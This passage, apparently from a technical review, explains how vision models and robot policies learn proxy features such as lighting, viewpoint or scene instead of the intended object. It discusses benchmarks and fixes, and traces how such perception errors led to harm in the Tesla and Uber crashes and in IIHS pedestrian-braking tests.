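The real software most similar to the red-shirt detector searches surveillance images for a person who fits a description. *Learning to Recognize Pedestrian Attribute* (2015), an early paper, explains that such software usually has to rely on distant, full-body views because clear close-ups are rare. Light and viewing angle make the same attribute look very different from image to image, and low resolution removes much of the useful detail. *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query* (2021), a review, adds that red clothing may look different in images from a fixed camera and a drone, and that the light differs between indoor and outdoor cameras. These systems therefore routinely face milder forms of the confounds in the robot example.

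The models' training labels may also be inconsistent. *UPAR* (2022) describes a combined collection of pedestrian pictures. For part of it, 16 paid annotators chose the colour of the upper and lower clothing from a list of eleven. They labelled each picture separately, using only what was visible in it, so the same person could get different colour labels in different pictures because of the light or a shadow.

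These labels describe the shirt's apparent colour rather than the colour of its cloth. If an annotator labels a white shirt under a red lamp as red, a detector that learns to output "red" has learned what the data specify, and a test with the same kind of labels counts that output as correct. Annotators have some colour constancy, so they would no doubt label many shirts correctly in tinted light. They would be least reliable when the light is strongly coloured and the figure is distant, which is where correct labels matter most for the detector.

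*UPAR* also provides two tests of how well a detector transfers to new data. In one, developers train on all but one of the component collections and test on the one left out. In the other, which is harder, they train on a single collection. Both tests can show that accuracy drops with unfamiliar cameras and places, but they cannot distinguish a detector that recognises red cloth from one that recognises a red appearance if the labels treat the two as the same. To distinguish them, each garment would need one label, decided in good light and applied to every picture of it.

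### Which garment is red?

A model can also wrongly report a red shirt when someone is wearing a blue shirt and red trousers, even in daylight. The picture contains a shirt and something red, but not a red shirt. Connecting each property with the right object is called *attribute binding*.

A model that scores a picture by counting how many words of a description it can find anywhere in the picture can't tell "red shirt, blue trousers" from "blue shirt, red trousers". The two descriptions contain the same four words, so a picture of either outfit scores four on both, however well the model recognises red, blue, shirts and trousers. Real models are more sophisticated, but a model trained to match pictures with captions can often pick the right caption without connecting colours to garments, because few captions in a collection differ only in which garment has which colour.

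Some evidence suggests that models have trouble with this. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Burapacheep and others as finding that models struggled to connect colour words with what is in a picture. Liang and colleagues describe the Burapacheep test as one of compositional colour comprehension, in which the answer depends on small differences in how colours and objects are combined.

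The counting task in *ColorBench* is rougher evidence. To count the red objects in a picture, a model has to connect a colour with each object separately. The best of the 32 models scored 50.5%, far below people. Much of the gap may come from difficulty with counting, since the models were also poor at counting the different colours in a picture. They were much better at identifying a single object by its colour, which suggests that they bind colour to objects more reliably when only one object matters.

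Separate labels for upper and lower clothing, like those in *UPAR*, help with this because they train a detector to give one answer for the shirt and another for the trousers. The detector may still use the wrong part of the picture for either answer. If most people in red shirts in the training data also wear blue jeans, it can learn to treat blue legs as evidence of a red shirt.

### Fewer errors, or errors in rarer cases?

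These results could mean that larger models and broader data are gradually removing the failure, or that they only confine it to conflict cases too rare to appear in the training data.

The material-matching results favour the first. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tested several generations of models of similar size, and the newer ones scored higher. LLaVA-1.6, with 34 billion parameters, scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion reached 60.9%, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion 72.2% and Qwen3.8 with 27 billion 77.0%, close to the 80.2% for people. Something other than size produced that improvement, perhaps better image encoders, broader data or different training.

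Newer models also improved more on odd pictures than on ordinary ones, whereas they should have improved mainly on ordinary ones if progress had only moved the errors. GPT-4.1 scored about 7 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT on ordinary pictures and 23 points higher on odd ones. Writing the test's descriptions and questions may have helped GPT-4.1. GPT-4o did not write them, and it still scored 6 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT on ordinary pictures and 15 points higher on odd ones.

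However, a model's score on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to its score on odd ones. DeepSeek-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same on ordinary pictures but differed by 11 points on odd ones. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest on ordinary pictures, but GPT-4.1 beat it by 6 points on odd ones. In *ColorBench*, GPT-4o was among the best models at questions about colour but among the worst when the colours changed. A developer who chose a model by its score on ordinary pictures could easily pick the wrong one for a room with coloured lamps.

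Sun and colleagues ask whether a model's constancy is *functional*, meaning that the light doesn't affect its answers, or only *correlational*, meaning that it has seen enough similar examples in training. Either kind of model would call a white wall white in evening light, since the web is full of such pictures, but the two would differ on a white shirt under a saturated red lamp. A public benchmark can also become less able to distinguish them over time, because its pictures, or others like them, can end up in the training data of later models.

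Average accuracy would be almost the same for a detector that often fails on conflict cases and one that rarely does. Suppose one picture in a thousand is a conflict case, and a detector is right on 99% of ordinary pictures but only 60% of conflict cases. Its average would be 98.96%, compared with 99% for a detector that was right on 99% of both. In a concert hall where red lamps make half the pictures conflict cases, the first detector's average would drop to 79.5%, while the second's would stay at 99%.

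The evidence supports the first interpretation, with qualifications. Models are improving on unusual pictures as well as ordinary ones, and one has matched people at judging materials under changing light. But on every benchmark that separated the proxy from the object, performance still dropped clearly for at least some models. The best models in ConstancyBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. None of these tests includes the strongest closed models of 2026, which may well do better.

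Even a perfect model can't resolve some conflict cases, because the picture contains no clue to the colour of the lamp. The best it can do is answer that it can't tell, but these benchmarks give no credit for that because they only score a choice between fixed options or a definite yes or no.

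## Do robots trained end to end learn proxies too?

In some robots, a detector locates a person in a red shirt, and a separate program, the planner, works out how to reach them. If the robot approaches the wrong person, an engineer can check the detector's output to see which program failed. In other robots, a single network takes in the camera images and the instruction and outputs movements directly, such as how far to turn each joint over the next second. Engineers call this *end-to-end* control. A *vision-language-action model* is a large network of this kind, which developers usually build from a vision-language model. They train it on *demonstrations*, recordings of a robot doing a task correctly, each with a written instruction.

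A network trained end to end has no "red shirt" output to inspect. Its activations may well contain something similar, but nobody has labelled them. Developers have to infer what the network responded to from the robot's movements, and a correct movement can result from the wrong feature.

### The brake light and the table

This problem is older than vision-language-action models. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called it *causal confusion*. In their example, a driving policy learns to imitate a person from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy can predict the braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. When the policy drives by itself, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it has no cue to start braking. A policy trained on recordings without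 the dashboard has to learn from the road, so it can drive better even though it has less information.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the requirement that such a policy breaks as a formula:

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Here a is the action, u is the feature that should determine it, and v is a shortcut feature that was correlated with u in the training data. The formula requires that v make no difference to the action once u is known.

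Suppose a robot is trained to fetch "the red cloth" in a room with a wooden table and a steel table, and the cloth is always on the wooden table. Someone then puts the cloth on the steel table, which is on the right, with the wooden table on the left. A policy that learned to find the cloth reaches right, but one that learned to find the wooden table reaches left. The second policy's probability of reaching right is 1 when the wooden table is on the right and 0 when it is on the left, even if the cloth is on the right both times.

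A coloured lamp should not affect which person the robot approaches, so its colour belongs to v in the formula. But a red shirt under a white lamp can look exactly like a white shirt under a red one. If the images are identical, a policy whose actions don't depend on the lamp has to treat the two shirts alike even under white light, so it can't pick out the red one. A policy can meet the condition and still find red shirts only if the rest of the picture reveals the lamp's colour.

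### When the scene overrides the instruction

In many robot datasets, each scene is paired with only one or a few tasks, so a policy can often guess the task from the picture. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions.

To separate the two, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Three well-known vision-language-action models succeed in 94% to 97% of its ordinary trials. The researchers kept the familiar scenes but gave new instructions that the robot could have carried out, 50 tasks in all:

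| Model | Did the new task | Did the familiar task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Unfamiliar tasks are harder anyway, so the low success rates alone don't prove that the scene caused the failures. The second column and a further test on 15 of the tasks are better evidence. When the researchers removed the object that belonged to the familiar task, average success with the same instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

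Their fix needs no new demonstrations. It compares the movement the policy makes with the instruction to the movement it makes from the picture alone, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_picture + ω (a_instruction − a_picture)

If the picture alone would move the gripper 10 cm left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm, the instruction has shifted the movement 6 cm right. Setting ω = 2 doubles that shift to 12 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right of its starting point. When a separately trained picture-only policy supplied a_picture, π0.5 did the new task in 21.7% of trials and the familiar one in 36.2%. On real robots, success rose by 17.2 points on average. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 2.1% in simulation, probably because the instruction hardly changed its movements, which left little to amplify.

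### How separate collections create proxies

Much larger datasets can have the same problem, even though they contain many rooms and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, which has over a million recorded episodes. The datasets come from many laboratories, each with its own robot, room and camera positions. Most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. The pictures therefore reveal which laboratory a demonstration came from, and the laboratory narrows down the task. In a simulator, three policies trained on this collection consistently picked up a coke can when the instruction was to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different datasets.

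The researchers measure how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, reveals about the relevant factors u, such as the task. They divide twice the information that the two share by the sum of their entropies, where entropy measures how varied a factor is. The result is 0 if v reveals nothing about u, and 1 if each reveals the other completely. For two equally large datasets that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, it comes to

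association = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is 1. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints in every combination, equally often, each of the four entropies is 2 bits. Then C is 8, and the association falls to 1/3.

The formula assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset. To test the idea, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on simulated tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. Each half of the training data paired a different range of bowl positions with a different range of camera viewpoints. They then tested the policies with the viewpoints swapped. When the viewpoints within each half varied little and the halves were far apart, all three policies relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. With more variation within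 the halves, or less distance between them, all three began to succeed, including π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets.

They repeated the test with a real AgileX PIPER arm and two cameras. At first, each camera view went with one object and its instruction. The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to add demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both views. The other was to use an image generator to redraw each demonstration as if from the other camera. People scored how strongly the policy followed the view instead of the instruction, from 0 to 1:

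| Training data for π0 | Reliance on the view | Success with the views swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added, from both views | 0 | 75% |
| Missing views generated | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though each original object still appeared from only one view. If the third object made up half the demonstrations from each view, the association would drop only from 1 to 0.4. But each view would then appear with two tasks, so the policy could no longer choose the right task without the instruction.

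### A coloured cup and a blue towel

Viewpoint changes the whole picture, whereas a shirt's colour affects only part of it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested colour directly on a real two-armed robot. The instruction told it to put a cup on the left or the right target. In training, the cup was always purple for the left and green for the right. In a second version, the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background. The researchers collected 100 demonstrations per task and then reversed the pairing, with 40 trials per model. They used SmolVLA and a version of it, SmolVLA-V1, built on an older vision-language model:

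| Cue | Model | Followed the cue | Succeeded | Succeeded after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 0% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 17.5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 27.5% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Cup colour alone was a weak proxy, but cup colour and towel together completely overrode the instruction in one model. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on large, easily extracted features. However, the researchers didn't test the towel without the cup colour, and they trained each model only once per condition.

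The table also shows that a policy's behaviour depends on more than its demonstrations. In simulation, π0 and SmolVLA had the same demonstrations, with the two tasks shown from widely separated viewpoints, but π0 followed the viewpoint in 99% of trials and SmolVLA in none. A stronger vision-language model did not necessarily make a better policy. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average benchmark score of those tested, but a policy built on it still often followed the viewpoint.

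Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to look inside a policy. They record the internal numbers, h, from which it computes the movement when instruction and cue conflict. They then compare h with its typical values for the two training situations. One, c_task, belongs to the situation with the same instruction, and the other, c_cue, to the situation with the same visual cue:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

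m is 1 when h equals c_cue and −1 when h equals c_task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint distance, m closely tracked how often the policy followed the cue. So someone can inspect a policy for reliance on a cue, but only if they already suspect that particular cue and can produce pictures that contradict it.

Their fix, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that learns to predict the task from the processed image alone, while the image-processing part of the policy learns to make that prediction fail. The image then becomes an unreliable guide to the task, so the policy learns to use the instruction. In the simulated viewpoint test, π0's success with swapped viewpoints rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped following the viewpoint. With π0.5, the fix worked in only two of three training runs, and average success in familiar situations fell from 66% to 45%. All the tests had just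 two tasks. For the red-shirt robot, the method could weaken a link between a room and an order, but it doesn't teach a policy to tell red cloth from red light.

### Guiding attention to the right objects

In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead control which part of the picture the policy uses. The title refers to the fovea, the small area of the eye with the sharpest vision. People first mark the relevant regions in recordings, such as the robot and the object it should grasp, and a small network learns from these to mark such regions in new pictures. While the policy trains, a second loss penalises differences between these marks and the regions the policy weights most, called its attention. The policy needs no marks after training.

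The researchers tested four models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task. The altered scenes had three to five irrelevant objects on the table. They also tested π0.5 on a real arm with five tasks, including assembling a lamp and folding cloth, and ran 30 trials per condition. There the alterations were spare furniture parts, socks or an open cabinet door. Averaged over the tasks, π0.5 succeeded as follows:

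| Setting | Ordinary training | With guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar scenes | 83% | 88% |
| Simulation, altered scenes | 41% | 71% |
| Real arm, familiar scenes | 60% | 69% |
| Real arm, altered scenes | 27% | 53% |

Extra objects can block the arm as well as mislead the policy, so the drop in altered scenes doesn't only measure reliance on shortcuts. But both versions faced the same obstacles, so obstruction can't explain the improvement. The researchers also report that the policy's attention matched the human marks far better afterwards, but this is weak evidence about what drives the movements because the second loss trains the policy to produce that match. Gerigk and colleagues tried a cruder penalty on all attention to the image, and π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of trials.

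None of the altered scenes had a different lamp. Guided attention might even do harm under coloured light, because a mask that covers only the shirt and the robot leaves out the wall, which may be the best clue to the lamp's colour.

### Is coloured light worse than a moved camera?

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO scenes in one respect at a time and tested ten models. The lighting changes covered colour, including red light, as well as direction, highlights and shadows. The table gives the drop in success in percentage points, averaged over the ten models and for two versions of one of them. The first version also has a camera on the robot's wrist, and the second has only the camera that looks at the whole scene:

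| What changed | Ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's position | 62.1 | 37.4 | 78.5 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 59.9 | 51.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 39.8 | 20.4 | 43.9 |
| Position of objects, extra objects | 29.7 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 11.3 | 27.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.1 |
| Background textures | 23.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

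Changes in camera position and starting pose clearly did more harm than changes in light, while changes in layout and light did about equal harm on average. The effect of light varied widely between models. Three that use only the scene camera lost between 50 and 72 points. Fei and colleagues suggest that the wrist camera's close view changes less with the lighting. When they blacked out the scene camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

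Some newer models cope well with a change of light, but not all of them do. These are the success rates on *LIBERO-Plus* for the models in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026):

| Source | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| *RoboSeed* | 65.7% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
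| *ΔWAM* | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

*ΔWAM* lists lighting and layout among the changes that remain difficult for its model. By contrast, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 points when the lighting changed, but 78.8 when the camera was moved.

These comparisons depend on how large each change is, and there is no common scale for a camera that moves by 75 degrees and a lamp that turns pink. *RoboSeed* also warns that the categories differ in difficulty. A small drop in performance under coloured light doesn't mean the policy judges colour well. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped with extra objects but failed much more often when the target object had moved, which suggests they had learned where to reach. A policy that reaches for a remembered place doesn't use the colour of the cloth,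 so it can't confuse red light with red cloth, but it would fail if two people in different shirts changed places.

On a real robot, Tong and colleagues found a different order. They trained π0 and Diffusion Policy, a policy that receives no instructions, on 200 recordings, and changed one aspect of the scene at a time. They also trained versions with artificial recordings, in which a video generator had given the originals new backgrounds and lighting. Each cell shows success without and then with the artificial recordings, in 20 trials each:

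| Policy and task | Familiar scene | Lighting | Extra objects | Background | Table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40% → 70% | 35% → 70% | 30% → 65% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 85% |
| π0, folding clothes | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 45% → 75% | 10% → 85% | 10% → 85% |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

New lighting hardly affected π0, but a new background or tabletop made it fail almost every time. Diffusion Policy failed after any change. The training recordings were visually uniform, so the background may have been a proxy here, though it wasn't in LIBERO. Tong and colleagues didn't move the camera in these trials.

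These results suggest that lighting is not usually the biggest problem for robot policies. Changes in camera position and starting pose lower performance more in simulation, and changes in background can lower it more in a real room. But none of these tests had a robot choose between a red shirt and a white one under a red lamp, so they provide little evidence of how often it would mistake the white shirt for the red one.

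### Why more data can fail to help

More demonstrations help when they show the same scene with different tasks and the same task in different scenes. In one simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success with new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The data were more varied, but each viewpoint now identified a single task, which made viewpoint an even better proxy for the task than before.

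Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was new. The tests used the same kinds of change as the new demonstrations, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds.

Artificial recordings bring a further risk, because a robot can learn errors in the generated video as proxies. Tong and colleagues scored how well π0's predicted movements matched the recorded ones, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes together. The score was 56 with equal amounts of real and artificial data, 60 with twice as much artificial data, 37 with three times as much and 54 with four times as much. They propose choosing the mixture before training, using a measure of how consistent the combined pictures are. Equal amounts came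 out best on that measure, although twice as much artificial data gave a slightly higher score. The robot trials compared the equal mixture only with real data, so they don't show that choosing the mixture carefully works better than simply adding artificial recordings.

For the robot that fetches the red cloth, a few dozen recordings with the red cloth on the steel table and a blue cloth on the wooden one would contradict the proxy, while a thousand more of the red cloth on the wooden table would leave it intact. The robot also needs recordings of red and white cloth under each coloured lamp, with enough of the room in view to show the colour of the light, unless it will only work under one lamp. Xing and colleagues advise developers to hold some factors fixed and systematically vary the ones that matter, rather than vary everything at once.

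## How does a wrong feature in perception become physical harm?

A detector that mistakes red light for red cloth can't hurt anyone by itself. It becomes dangerous when a machine moves, or fails to slow down, because of its answer. Suppose a warehouse has a robot cart that drives at 2 m/s and should slow to 0.5 m/s near people on foot, who wear red shirts. Four stages connect the shirt to the wheels:

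- The camera records the light and corrects the white balance.
- Ten times a second, the detector takes a frame and answers "red shirt" or "no red shirt".
- The planner lowers the speed limit if there is a red shirt ahead.
- The motor controller brakes until the cart is within the limit.

Each stage uses only the output of the one before it. If the detector misses a worker under a blue lamp, the planner receives the same input as it would for an empty aisle. It keeps the cart at full speed, which would be right if the aisle were empty, and the motor controller carries out that decision.

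The detector has little time to recover from a miss. Braking at 1 m/s², the cart needs about 1.9 m to slow from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. If the detector can recognise a shirt from 3 m away and the software needs a tenth of a second to process a frame, only the first five frames come early enough for the cart to slow down in time. If the detector misses the shirt in all five, the cart reaches the worker faster than 0.5 m/s. At 2 m/s it has 16 times as much kinetic energy as at 0.5 m/s.

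Many robots also have a bump sensor that stops them on contact, whatever the detector's output. Smart and colleagues point out that this safeguard is less effective if the robot weighs 300 pounds and is moving quickly.

### False alarms and misses

The blue lamp makes the detector miss a red shirt. A red lamp causes false alarms, so the cart might slow down for a stack of white boxes, which wastes time and could surprise the driver of a forklift behind it. For this cart, a miss is clearly worse than a false alarm.

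A false alarm is the dangerous error for a robot ordered to approach people in red shirts, because it sends the robot after the wrong person, while a miss only makes it leave someone alone. A false alarm is also the dangerous error for Grimm's apple-picking robot, which drives its gripper towards a picture of a balloon on somebody's shirt. So the harm depends on what the planner does with a detection as well as on how often the detector is wrong.

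Developers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles, that each gives a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. The result depends on how the planner combines them:

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | 1% | About 2% |
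| Brake only if both sensors detect it | 19% | 0.01% |

Needless hard braking is itself dangerous, so developers have a reason to prefer the second rule. In both fatal car crashes described below, precautions the designers had taken against false alarms also made it harder for the car to brake.

### Why a proxy's errors are worse than random ones

If the cart's detector misses 10% of frames at random, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But a blue lamp affects all five frames, so if the first fails because the shirt has too little red in it, the other four fail for the same reason. The chance of five misses is then the chance of meeting a worker under a blue lamp.

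Suppose that this happens in 2% of encounters, and that the detector is otherwise perfect:

| Cause of the misses | Average miss rate per frame | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Blue lamp | 2% | 1 in 50 |

On an ordinary test that counts frames, the second detector looks five times better. In the warehouse it is 2,000 times as likely to miss a worker completely. With both causes together, the chance of n misses in a row is

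P = q + (1 − q) rⁿ

where q is the share of encounters under the blue lamp and r is the random miss rate elsewhere. A faster camera increases n, which quickly shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first.

More cameras don't help either if they rely on the same proxy. If three cameras each missed 10% of frames independently, all three would miss the same frame once in 1,000 times. But if they feed the same colour-based detector, they all fail under the blue lamp, and the chance of a miss stays at 1 in 50. A laser scanner measures distance, so the lamp's colour affects it much less. If the scanner misses 5% of workers and the lamp has no effect on it, both systems fail in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of encounters. Laser scanners also have blind spots. Smart and colleagues mention glass and thin objects such as table legs, and add that a camera might find the table legs but fail with a person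 in plaid trousers.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is optimistic even for a detector without a proxy, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. A worker half hidden behind a shelf is hard to detect in all of them. Errors from a proxy have one advantage over purely random misses, because people can reproduce them and, once they know the cause, remove it, for example by replacing the blue lamp.

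### Automatic braking and reflective clothing

A test of production cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found misses that recurred in this way. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether clothing that helps drivers notice pedestrians also helps cars that brake by themselves. They drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from 2023, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark.

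The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips make the pattern of walking visible, which helps human drivers recognise a person. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The researchers tested each combination up to three times with the dummy coming from the near side of the road and up to three times from the far side, ending a series early when the result was clear.

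The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in only 2%, a single run. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy. These are the results with low beams for the two cars that had trouble, with no lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux in that order:

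| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda lost most of its speed for a dummy in plain black but did not brake at all when the strips were added. The Honda did not slow in any run with the jacket or the strips. Repeating the run didn't help, just as more frames don't help under the blue lamp.

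Poor visibility can't explain this, because the strips made the dummy easier to see. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the bright strips as separate pieces instead of a complete human form. If so, it had come to rely on an unbroken outline as a proxy for a person. But the study measured only braking, so it doesn't show that the software had learned this proxy. The researchers leave open whether the fault lies in the sensors or the detection software.

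The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night-time evaluation. The dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey warn that such dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly. The Subaru, which had the highest rating, "superior", stopped completely in all but one run, so the failure is avoidable with 2023 technology.

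Three cars are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the collision percentages depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose. Tests by AAA, the US motoring organisation, suggest that the problem is not limited to these models. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others.

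### Was the truck a cloud?

Smart and colleagues illustrate syntactic failure with both the red shirt and a fatal crash. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. A truck turned left across his lane, and the car went under its white semitrailer without braking. Smart and colleagues summarise the sensor system's error as "the truck is a cloud", and cite a newspaper article from January 2017.

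The phrase probably goes back to Tesla's first statement. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company wrote on 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) presented this as the camera failing to distinguish the two. A different explanation appeared within days. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Fatality* (2016), Tesla had indicated that the system interpreted the high, wide side of the trailer as an overhead sign. The first error would be the camera failing to separate an object from its background, and the second would be the software finding the object but giving it a harmless label.

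The official investigations confirmed neither. NHTSA (2017), the US road safety regulator, found that the camera's processor classified vehicles using a large dataset of images taken from behind, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. Automatic braking also required the camera and the radar to agree, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. So neither sensor was suited to detecting a truck crossing the road, and a miss by either one was enough to prevent braking.

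NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed the braking systems in its models up to 2016 to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. An earlier project had excluded such crashes, partly because braking for them could cause more false alarms. NHTSA identified no defect because the system had worked as designed.

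The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not," identify the truck. The NTSB recovered no images of the crash from the car's camera. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness reported no problem with glare. These conditions don't rule out Tesla's first account, because a white trailer in full sunlight might still have had little contrast with a bright sky.

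The investigators therefore documented narrow training data but did not show that the classifier had learned a proxy. A classifier trained on the backs of vehicles may well have relied on features found only there, such as a pair of tail lights. Showing this would have required testing it on trailers with and without those features. The cloud is at best a loose description of a system that failed to identify a kind of object it was not designed to recognise.

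The car's perception was only part of the cause. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways with controlled access, but the car let him use it elsewhere. Smart and colleagues write that he was watching a film. But the NTSB found no evidence that any phone, computer or other connected device was in use, although damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

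In 2019, another Tesla with partial automation hit the side of a crossing semitrailer, this time in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB obtained about six seconds of video from the car's forward camera. Such video can show whether the trailer was visible, but not which feature the software used or ignored.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The records are much more detailed for the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a test car of Uber's self-driving division hit her. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software then made of her:

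| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
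| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

The wrong labels led to harm because the next program used them, along with earlier positions, to predict each object's path. Whenever the woman's label changed, the program stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not measure her movement and treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough, the program assumed that she would follow her lane like a typical vehicle or bicycle. It did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until it was too late.

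The labels kept changing in this case, whereas the red-shirt detector under a blue lamp gives the same wrong answer in every frame. Because the planner discarded the history at each change, it consistently failed to predict the crossing. If it had kept the earlier positions, it would have had her direction and speed even without the right label.

The software then delayed the car's response. When it detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would sound a warning and slow gradually instead of braking fully.

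According to the NTSB, the software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited emergency braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 29 m to stop, but only about 24 m remained. Braking immediately at the limit would still have cut the speed to below 20 mph, whereas the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. This calculation is idealised, because real brakes take time to reach full force and Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase.

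The operator, who was supposed to be the safeguard, was streaming a television programme and looked down until about a second before the crash. The company had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and the NTSB criticised its oversight and safety culture.

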